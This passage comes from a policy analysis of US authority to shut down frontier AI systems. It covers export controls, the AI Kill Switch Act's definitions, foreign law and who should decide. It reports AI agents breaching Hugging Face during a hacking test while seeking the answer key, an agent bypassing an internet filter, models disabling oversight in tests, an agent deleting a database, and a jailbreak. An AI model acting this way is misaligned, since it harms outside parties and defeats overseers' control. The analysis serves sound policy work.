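The Commerce Department used to view remote access similarly. Mayer Brown cites three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which did not treat using software over the internet as an export. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House probably would not have passed the bill if it thought Commerce already had this power.

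Commerce could answer that access is a real danger because foreign developers can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on its answers, a practice known as *distillation*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. Programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct some of a program's original code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

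Rozenshtein found the order's legal basis plausible, partly because some of the model's answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. The Harvard essay objects that Commerce's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. The letter's worldwide reach is also hard to explain, because the military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter barred Canadians too.

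No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal judge to cancel the order. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce can therefore claim the same power again, and the next developer can still dispute that it exists.

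Even if the order was lawful, it restricted who could use the models and did not require them to be shut down. If an agent on its developer's servers in Virginia started attacking hospitals, and only American employees had access to it, a ban on foreign access would not stop it. The June ban led to a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from the rest. A developer that checks passports could obey the same order and keep its model online.

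### How far the case supports Lieu

Lieu calls the export order "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". He complains that there were no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects.

He is right about thresholds, because developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was and could disagree completely about the same report. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same.

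His complaint about graduated options is overstated. The law allowed partial restrictions, though nobody had planned them in advance. Commerce could have restricted fewer users from the start, and it let some users back on 26 June.

The sceptic is right that the government can act fast when a developer complies, and it may not need a formal order. On 26 June another AI developer said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. This was probably OpenAI, since Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions White House clampdowns on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But a request works only if the company is willing to agree, and according to Sacks, Anthropic was not.

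Using export law also made the problem seem to be about nationality. The same Politico article reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" after the sudden restrictions. A law that stopped dangerous systems for everyone might do less diplomatic damage, though foreign customers would still depend on a decision made in Washington.

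In its statement objecting to the directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June case therefore gives Congress a good reason to set out in law when and how officials may intervene. It is weaker evidence that officials need the power to shut systems down completely because, according to Anthropic, the right response was a better classifier.

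### Emergency powers and product recalls

Several other American laws let officials interrupt a business, and each requires them to show something different.

| Power | What officials must establish | What they can do | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A national emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least largely from abroad | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Fits a domestic accident badly; exempts "informational materials" |
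| Defense Production Act | That the measure promotes national defence | Put government orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Congress wrote it mainly to get things produced |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or a threat of war, which the president must proclaim | Close wire communication facilities | Could cut off far more than one AI system |
| FDA food recall | A reasonable probability that bad food will cause serious illness or death | Order a recall if the company will not do it voluntarily | Covers only food |
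| CPSC product recall | A substantial product hazard, normally after a hearing | Order the company to stop sales and to repair, replace or refund | A hosted model may not count as a consumer product |
| NHTSA vehicle recall | A safety-related defect | Order the maker to tell owners and fix the defect | Covers AI inside vehicles only |

A determined administration could try to stretch the emergency powers, for example by using the Defense Production Act to allocate a data centre's computers to other work, which would stop the model running on them. But the developer could challenge this in court, and a judge might well ask why a law for increasing military supplies should let officials shut down an AI model.

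*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully cut off electricity to data centres if an AI system escaped its operator's control. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, authorities would realistically need a court order. Even that might do little at first, because on-site backup power can keep data centres running, as it did in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid.

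At the state level, California has no power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In November Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended creating this power, but the state legislature would have to approve it.

Lieu's comparison with recalls works better as a model for a new law than as a description of what officials can do about AI today. For each kind of recall, Congress named the danger and usually gave the company a chance to respond first. Recalls are therefore a better precedent for a shutdown authority with clear conditions than for a general power to intervene.

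In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its AI driver-assistance system, did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla sent out a software update and owners kept using their cars, so a recall can repair a system without shutting it down.

But NHTSA had opened its investigation in August 2021, more than two years earlier. That pace may be tolerable for a defect that causes occasional crashes, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that can do its damage in an afternoon. The need for speed is one of the better reasons for a separate emergency power over AI, though acting quickly also means that officials will have less evidence when they use it.

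### The EU, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act contains both a duty to make AI systems stoppable and something close to government authority to shut them down, but the two cover different systems. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to halt the system safely with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

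That duty does not apply yet. A change to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Once the duty applies, it will depend on what a system is used for, so a frontier model will not fall under it just for being powerful.

Where "necessary and appropriate", Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. General-purpose models include the frontier models behind the main chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce these requests since August 2026, and a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

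An American drafter could copy the Act's option to either restrict or withdraw a model. The Act is less useful in an emergency, because Article 93 sets no deadline measured in hours and the Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. Taking a model off the European market would also leave it running in the United States.

Britain has no law written for shutting down frontier models, and the government's September 2026 update on its AI plans listed no frontier AI bill. Ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough, and the regulations last at most 30 days. The Act could probably support an order to stop a system, but it does not require developers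 to prepare for one.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI give regulators a more routine power to order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, and a violation can involve illegal content as well as safety. They show that ordering a hosted service to stop is legally simple when the government has wide discretion. They don't help much with a developer's internal systems, because they exclude companies that develop AI without offering it to the public.

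### What companies have stopped by themselves

Developers can stop their own systems without an order, and in 2026 they sometimes did. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes.

On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then announced a wider pause on all other training and testing of its most capable models and on any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

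OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, which it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

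These pauses count against the claim that developers never put safety ahead of speed. A two-week delay hurts a company racing its competitors, and no shutdown law forced OpenAI to accept one. But most of the pauses followed an embarrassing failure, at a time when both companies had reason to fear regulation. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again.

Pausing training is also easier than withdrawing a product that customers rely on. The closest test of withdrawing a deployed model is the June case, in which Sacks says Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable. Anthropic thought the danger was minor, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do in a real emergency. But the case shows that a company and the government can disagree about whether an emergency exists.

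Companies can also take back their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

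The rewrite is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The same risk is a good argument for a law, which could bind all the large American developers at once, although foreign competitors would be free to continue. But the rewrite was about pausing development, so it does not show that Anthropic would neglect its ability to switch off a running model.

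### Review, audits and incident reports

Some bills would rely more on finding dangers early, and a review before release can find them before anyone depends on the model. Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that set up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reported. Companies can choose whether to take part. Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

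Fable shows the limits of reviewing a model in advance. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested the safeguards with Anthropic for thousands of hours in total. Three days after launch, the US government still decided that the safeguards were inadequate. Even a careful review will sometimes miss a danger that people discover after release, and someone must then decide what to do about a model already in use.

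Audits let an outsider check a developer's claims. The FRONTIER Act would set rules for audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting, and as introduced it would stop states from adding substantive obligations in those areas. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws stand. The rewrite would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

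In June, independent auditors could have tested whether Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers anything that other models did not, which was the central factual dispute. Officials might then have settled for a new classifier, or they might have had better evidence for a shutdown. But if an agent were already causing damage, an auditor could only advise. The FRONTIER Act provides for audits and also includes a power to suspend or restrict development.

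Incident reports help officials notice a danger and learn from it afterwards. Moran introduced a separate bill in June to create a federal framework for such reports, a month before he joined Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act. Under that act's own reporting rule, companies have 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about a covered incident. That may be enough time to establish what went wrong, but it is far too long for officials to stop the harm while it is happening.

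The sponsors do not seem to regard these measures as substitutes for a shutdown law. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress for both mandatory incident reports and government authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Congress could reasonably pass the reporting and audit rules first, since officials' mistakes would harm users less under those rules. But if a developer refused to stop a dangerous system, the government would still have to rely on the improvised powers it had in June.

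## Deciding which systems and incidents a shutdown law covers

A law that replaced those improvised powers would have to define which systems it covers and what must happen before officials can act. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover the systems of very few companies, but a wide range of misbehaviour by those systems might count as an incident. Even so, the bill may not cover either of the two events its sponsors give as reasons for it.

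### The systems and companies in the bill

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "covered technology" as an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The secretary of homeland security would value that computing at American cloud rental prices, so a developer with its own cheap data centres couldn't avoid coverage by showing that it had paid less.

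Cloud prices change, though. Suppose a rented chip does 1.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations an hour and costs $2 an hour. A model that took 10²⁶ calculations to develop used about 67 million chip-hours, worth about $133 million, so the bill covers it. If the rent falls to $1.40 an hour, the same computing is worth about $93 million. The bill does not specify whether the secretary should use the price at the time of development or the current one. If the secretary used the current price, old models would drop out of the law as chips got cheaper, even though the models were no safer.

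A threshold that counts calculations avoids this problem. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined that number with a cost of $100 million. But developers learn to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so this threshold goes out of date too.

The bill's coverage also depends on which computing counts. Broadband Breakfast describes the test as the cost of training the system, but the bill uses the word "developed", which could include failed attempts and later adjustments. If a company spent $70 million on the final training run and $50 million on earlier experiments, the bill would cover the model only if "developed" included those experiments.

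A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions together:

1. It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
2. It makes that technology available to third parties, for instance through a hosted service.
3. With its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year.

Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle* reported the $100 million and $500 million thresholds as alternatives. That would make the law much broader, because it would cover a company with a cheap but popular AI product.

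The first condition could include companies that build products on someone else's model. For example, a software company might rent a frontier model and earn $600 million a year from a coding tool based on it. The company could cut off its own customers, but it couldn't stop the model, which runs on another company's computers. The duty is to be able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity", so a court might limit the duty to companies that control the model. It would be better for Congress to write that limit into the law.

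Companies that offer or operate a covered technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. This exemption has little effect at first, since almost no one earns $500 million from non-commercial use. It would matter more if the secretary later lowered the revenue threshold. The secretary cannot remove the exemption by rule, so a charity or university with a very dangerous model would stay exempt however low the threshold went.

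The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in national security, and how developers make their model weights available. It sets no upper or lower limit on the thresholds, so the law could cover nobody under one secretary and hundreds of companies under the next.

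Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, would also decide which incidents count. But the bill lets the secretary update only the definitions of companies and systems, so changing the definition of a covered incident would take another act of Congress.

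### A new model with no revenue last year

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned no revenue in 2025, and neither did any other model released in 2026. If "such technology" means one particular model, the revenue test would exclude new frontier models when people know least about them.

Reporters have understood the revenue test differently. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* described it as revenue from "a model", while Clubic described it as revenue linked to AI in general. At least three readings are plausible, and they give different results for a model launched this year.

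| The company releasing the new model | Each model must pass the test | One older model can qualify the whole company | The company adds up revenue from all covered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned $2 billion last year from one older model | New model not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Earned $200 million last year from each of three older models | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Had no covered model last year | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

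If the test applies to each model separately, a model launched in July 2026 that earned $400 million that year and $900 million in 2027 would not come under the law until January 2028. By then its developer might well have replaced it. A company that released a new model every year could avoid the law almost permanently.

Congress is very unlikely to have wanted that, and the wording somewhat supports the broader readings. The revenue test is part of the definition of a company, and the duty applies to "a covered technology" of that company, without a further test for each model. "Technology" can also refer to a whole category, as in "a company that makes money from battery technology".

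Under a fourth reading, the covered technology is the service. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI, so a chatbot service that earned billions last year might remain the same covered technology after its developer upgrades it to a new model. This reading would cover an upgrade to an existing service but not a separate product.

The secretary could settle the question in the first yearly update, though a company might argue in court that the secretary had rewritten the definition instead of updating it. Congress could avoid the dispute by changing "from such technology" to "from one or more covered technologies".

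That change would still leave out newcomers. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models, and have no duties under the bill until its revenue reached $500 million in a calendar year. The computing test already excludes most small companies, so the revenue test mainly adds an exemption for well-funded companies that haven't sold much yet, and it's hard to see why their models would be safer.

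### Four kinds of covered incident

The secretary can issue an emergency order only after one of four things has happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Covered incident | Harm required | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down | None | Who or what has to interfere |
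| Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Whether separate failures add up |
| A system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | How minor the concealment can be |
| Loss of control | None | What counts as a goal the developer or operator did not intend |

Only the definition of unintended conduct requires that someone be hurt. The other definitions reasonably leave this out, because if a system has started to hide what it is doing or to resist being switched off, waiting for ten deaths would give up the best chance to prevent them. But without a harm requirement, only their wording separates serious events from trivial ones, and it doesn't do this very well.

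A hacker or an angry employee, not just the AI system, could interfere with a shutdown instruction. Officials might even argue that a company's managers had interfered by delaying an instruction while they consulted their lawyers. If the purpose is to catch systems that resist being stopped, Congress could add "by the covered technology", as it did for concealment.

Even a very minor omission could count as concealment. An agent that leaves one step out of its work log has arguably concealed an action from monitoring. The bill also refers to a system's "intention", but researchers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, let alone how to prove that one was hiding them.

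For unintended conduct, the bill does not require the harm to come from a single event or occur within a set time. Millions of people ask chatbots about their health, and one chatbot's mistakes could contribute to ten deaths over several years. If a faulty AI coding tool costs 10,000 businesses $10,000 each, the damage totals $100 million. These harms resemble those caused by other defective products, and an emergency order may be the wrong response.

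The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples:

- acting against instructions in a context involving critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context";
- changing operating rules or safety restrictions without permission;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gaining access to its own model weights without permission.

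The Homeland Security Act, which the bill would amend, already defines critical infrastructure, but nothing defines "another high-stakes context". Surgery surely qualifies, but it is unclear whether a home loan, a criminal trial or a company's payroll does. The four examples of unintended goals follow the word "including", so others could also count.

The phrase "loss-of-control scenario" also appears in the U.S. Senate text of the 2025 bill mentioned above. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the Senate bill's definition of "adverse AI incident" includes such scenarios, along with deceptive behaviour by AI systems and major harm to civil liberties or labour markets. That bill would use the term in a federal programme for evaluating AI, where a vague definition does limited damage. But in the AI Kill Switch Act, the definition would help decide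 when an official may switch off a service that millions of people use.

The word "goal" causes a different problem, because systems often do harm while pursuing exactly the goal someone gave them. In Lieu's example, an agent robs a bank to pay for a gallon of milk. Its goal is still to buy milk, and only its method is unintended. On a narrow reading of Lieu's bill, this would not be a loss of control unless the robbery counted as one of the bill's listed examples.

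A broader reading would treat getting money from the bank as a goal in itself. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, describes loss of control as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. That description is probably closer to what the sponsors want. A drafter could cover such actions by adding "or uses a method" after "pursues a goal" and requiring that the method be dangerous.

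In another of Lieu's cases, an AI agent deleted a software company's database in April. The agent was doing real work, apparently trying to fix a login problem, so the exclusion for tests would not apply. It afterwards produced a message admitting that it had "violated every principle" it was given. If a company's main database is a high-stakes context, and the system also met the cost and revenue tests, this was probably a covered incident. If the database is not a high-stakes context, the deletion may have been an ordinary business accident.

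The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, so a minor incident should not lead to a shutdown. But a company would have to report every covered incident and could be fined up to $2 million a day for violating the rules. Cautious companies might report every odd thing their agents did, and officials would have to find the few serious cases among the reports.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

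Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and told the public the next day.

The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. Roll Call quoted OpenAI as saying that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Clubic reported that OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

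The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Lieu says they were trying to get the test's answer key, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Anadolu Agency concluded that the breach the sponsors cite would not necessarily have triggered the law, and Broadband Breakfast raised the same doubt. The doubt arises because the law excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing".

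A company in OpenAI's position could make a fairly strong case that the exclusion applies. The agents were in a planned evaluation throughout, and nobody had put them to work for customers. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods. *Other* structured testing must therefore lack at least one of those features, so the company could argue that a test still counts as structured testing after its environment stops being controlled.

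The opposite reading depends on the word "outside". The evaluation took place on OpenAI's computers, but the breach took place on the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Those servers were real systems, not simulations of real-world conditions. Similarly, if a car company's test driver left the track and hit a house, the crash would be outside the test.

The second argument fits the law's purpose better, and a judge might well accept it. But the wording leaves doubt, which a company could use to resist an order during an attack.

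It is also unclear whether the bill covers the unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill applies to systems a company offers to third parties, which would exclude that model. But this condition, like the revenue test, is part of the bill's definition of a company. If OpenAI meets that definition through its released models, the duty could extend to its unreleased ones. A drafter who wants that result should state it explicitly.

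Officials would also have to show that the breach was one of the four kinds of incident. It killed nobody and probably did much less than $100 million in damage, so loss of control is the kind most likely to apply. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that this was "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". Lieu agrees that the model had no malice and was trying to finish its "homework". If only the final goal matters, the breach as both men describe it doesn't fit the bill's definition of loss of control. It fits better if breaking into another company counts as a separate goal.

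No wording of the definition would have stopped this attack, because it ended a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Until then, officials would not have known which company to give an order to, or what to order it to do. Under the bill's 15-day reporting rule, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell Homeland Security. A wider definition would have mattered more after 20 July, if OpenAI had been unwilling to contain the agents itself.

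Dropping the exclusion for tests altogether would be a mistake. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said in the sponsors' press release that advanced models had tried to disable their own oversight during controlled testing. Developers run such tests to provoke this behaviour before a model reaches the public. If every test that provoked it counted as a covered incident, a developer could reduce its legal trouble by testing less.

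But accidents during testing are too common to ignore. Lieu notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into outside systems during tests. In an interview on 6 August, posted by his office as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said that the most advanced closed models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies". The best-known examples all began in tests, so his main evidence for urgency comes from events that his bill might exclude.

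The exclusion could also produce odd results. The OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September was in a training run, which is arguably not testing. The bill might therefore cover that small incident but not the much larger attack on Hugging Face.

Congress could keep the exclusion but have it end when a system gains access to computers whose owner has not agreed to the test. The law would then cover the Hugging Face breach but not ordinary red-teaming. It would still cover some harmless mistakes, such as an agent connecting to the wrong server and doing nothing there, so it would need an exception for trivial contact.

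### The June directive as a test case

The sponsors also cite the Commerce Department's June directive, issued in response to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable. Nobody had reported an incident that the bill would cover. Fable had not interfered with a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors, or caused deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires.

The Department of Homeland Security would have had a weak case for an emergency order under the bill. An official could argue that the jailbreak was a loss of control, since Anthropic did not intend Fable to help people attack computers. But Fable was doing what its users asked, and those users were researchers looking for weaknesses, which sounds a lot like structured testing.

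The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill deals with models that go rogue or have "insufficient guardrails". In the same release, Brad Carson said the government could act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Both descriptions are broader than the bill's emergency power, which applies only if an incident "has occurred". The bill mentions credible risks only as something for the secretary to consider when setting rules about what companies must be able to do.

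If Lieu's bill had been law in June, officials could still have used export controls, because the bill does not limit them. They would have had good reason to, since the bill's new power would not have covered that case. The bill would therefore not have replaced the improvised use of export controls in the case Lieu cites to argue for it.

The bill's narrowness is defensible if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things. In that case, the government should not have intervened, and a law that withheld the power would have worked well. But then the sponsors should not cite the case as a problem their bill solves. If they think officials were right to act, the bill needs a trigger that covers dangerous weaknesses nobody has yet exploited.

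### Search engines and medical software

Rand Paul had the opposite worry when he blocked John Kennedy's bill in September. A News reported that he warned an open-ended mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical applications. Kennedy had said his bill would apply to anyone who wants to "sell an advanced AI model in the United States". "Advanced" is vague, and Kennedy did not mention a minimum cost or revenue.

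Paul's objection fits that description fairly well, but it is much weaker against the Lieu-Moran bill, at least for medical software. A company that sells a prescription checker for $30 million a year is far below the revenue threshold, and its software probably took far less than $100 million of computing to develop. Doctors would not have to build a kill switch into anything, but they could temporarily lose the software if it ran on a frontier model that the government had ordered offline.

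The revenue test is harder to apply to search engines. A large company that uses a frontier model to write answers above its search results operates a system that incorporates a covered technology and offers that system to the public. Whether it meets the test depends on how much of its advertising income comes "from such technology". If the search engine earns $100 billion a year and the company attributes 1% of that to the AI answers, it has $1 billion in covered revenue. If only direct payments for the model count, it may have none.

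The law could reasonably cover the AI answers, because the same model may also power agents that can do real damage. But the duty should apply only to the model and the features that use it, so that a problem with the AI answers does not put ordinary search at risk. The bill may leave this limit unclear, because its definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI.

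Paul's worry may apply more to the Lieu-Moran bill over time, since a future secretary could lower the thresholds by rule. Congress could set a minimum that only new legislation could lower. That would reassure small companies, but it would delay the government's response if a cheap model turned out to be dangerous.

### The choices for a drafter

The drafter first has to decide whether officials may act on a risk or only after an event. If the law requires an event, officials must point to something that has happened, which a court can check later, but they may have to wait until someone is harmed. With a jailbreak like the one in June, the government would have had to wait until criminals used it.

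By contrast, the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk partly as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A trigger based on risk would let officials act before anyone was hurt, but they would have to predict the harm. As the June dispute showed, a company and the government can judge the same evidence very differently. A risk trigger is also easier to abuse, because a bad prediction is harder to disprove than a false claim about something that has already happened.

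One compromise would let an imminent risk justify a short restriction but require an actual incident for a full shutdown. Officials should then have to show that the system adds something substantial to what attackers can already do with other tools. That condition would have required the people deciding the June case to consider its central question, which was whether Amazon's jailbreak really mattered.

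The law also has to specify whether it covers systems that a developer uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act does cover them, because its definition includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. One reason to cover them is that a developer's most capable model is often unreleased, as in the Hugging Face breach. Mistakenly shutting down an unreleased model would also hurt fewer people than shutting down a released one, because no hospital or business depends on it. The main drawback is that officials would gain power over private research and could delay a company's next product. Limiting that power to cases where a system affects someone outside the company would still cover the Hugging Face breach but leave most research alone.

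The remaining choice is whether to base thresholds on cost or on what a system can do. A company can calculate its computing costs from its own records and know before training whether the law will apply. But cost is only a rough guide to danger. A $20 million model trained for hacking may be more dangerous than a video generator that took $150 million worth of computing.

A capability threshold directly targets what makes a system dangerous. Bernie Sanders proposed an extreme version, a ban on systems that surpass human intelligence, but there is no agreed test for that. Narrower capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, are easier to measure, but the results depend on who runs the test and how hard they try. A developer also might not learn that its model is over the threshold until after training it.

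The Lieu-Moran bill already combines cost and capability to some extent, because the secretary must consider capabilities when updating the cost-based definitions. A clearer version would presume that the law covers every model above the cost threshold, exempt a model if its developer shows by testing that it is harmless, and let the secretary add a cheaper model that fails the same tests. It would also drop the revenue test, or at least not apply it to models that testing has shown to be dangerous. The government would then need people who could run those tests quickly and well, and companies would be less certain which of their models the law covers.

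## Deciding who may order a shutdown and how the power is limited

Even if Congress defines a covered incident carefully, someone has to decide whether one has happened and whether a system must stop. Senator John Kennedy's bill leaves the decision to the developer, while the Lieu-Moran bill lets the Department of Homeland Security overrule the developer. Congress could also require the approval of a court or an independent commission. These decision-makers differ in what they know, how fast they can act and what might bias them.

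### Leaving the switch with the developer

The New York Sun reports that Kennedy considers his AI Emergency Button Act imperfect but necessary. His worst case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to A News, he fears this could put a model beyond effective human control.

A developer usually knows more about its system than anyone else. It has the logs and the engineers who can read them, and it can block an account within minutes without asking permission. But it can still miss things. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to work out that its own agents were responsible.

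Money is the obvious source of bias, since the developer loses revenue by stopping a system and might pay for only part of a disaster. Its lawyers may also worry that a shutdown will look like an admission of fault. The temptation to keep the system running would be even stronger in Kennedy's worst case, because a company whose models have started to improve themselves may be pulling ahead of its competitors and would have to give up that lead over a warning that might be false.

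Kennedy's approach could still change how companies behave. A developer that had a working switch and didn't use it could hardly tell a jury that it had no way to prevent the damage. Congress could go further without giving officials the power to order a shutdown. For example, it could require each developer to write down in advance when it will use the switch and who will decide, and it could protect employees who report dangers. Broadband Breakfast reports that H.R. 8516, a package of AI proposals from Obernolte and Lieu, includes support for whistleblowers. None of this would help, however, if a company sincerely but wrongly believed that a danger was minor.

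### Giving the power to an executive agency

Under the Lieu-Moran bill, the secretary of homeland security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA hears from many companies and from the intelligence services, so it may notice that an AI system is attacking several victims before the system's developer does, but it knows much less than the developer about how the system works. CISA mostly advises private companies and rarely gives them orders. It used to enforce security rules at chemical plants, but Congress let that programme lapse in 2023.

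The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the commerce secretary instead. WLRN reports that the bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The Commerce Department already tests AI models, so it may be better placed than Homeland Security to judge a technical dispute. Sanders and Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to The Standard. That department might eventually have more expertise than either of the others, but it would first have to compete for experts with the companies it regulates.

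Agencies can act within hours. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, for example, took effect as soon as it arrived. The main worry is that an order could depend on what the president thinks of the company, because the president can dismiss any department's secretary.

Politics could also prevent a needed shutdown order. The Lieu-Moran bill allows the secretary to act but never requires it. A president who calls the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax", as Trump did in September, may not want the secretary to shut down a leading American model.

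### Involving a court or an independent commission

A court has no staff watching AI systems, so a judge knows only what the two sides present. A court's main advantage is its independence, because federal judges keep their jobs for life. In an emergency, a federal judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours, normally for up to 14 days, even before hearing from the other side. But a judge who has heard only the government's account of a technical danger will probably grant the government's request.

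A specialist commission could combine expertise with some independence. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut until 1989, while its owner changed the management and retrained the operators. The commission already had inspectors at nuclear plants, and an AI commission would need something similar to act as confidently.

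It might also be less independent than its designers hoped. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent federal boards while they challenged their dismissals in court.

Another option is to share enforcement with the states. A House discussion draft from June would have let them opt in as "emergency co-enforcers", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But the federal government could have frozen any state's lawsuit by filing its own case, so the states would have been a weak check on federal power.

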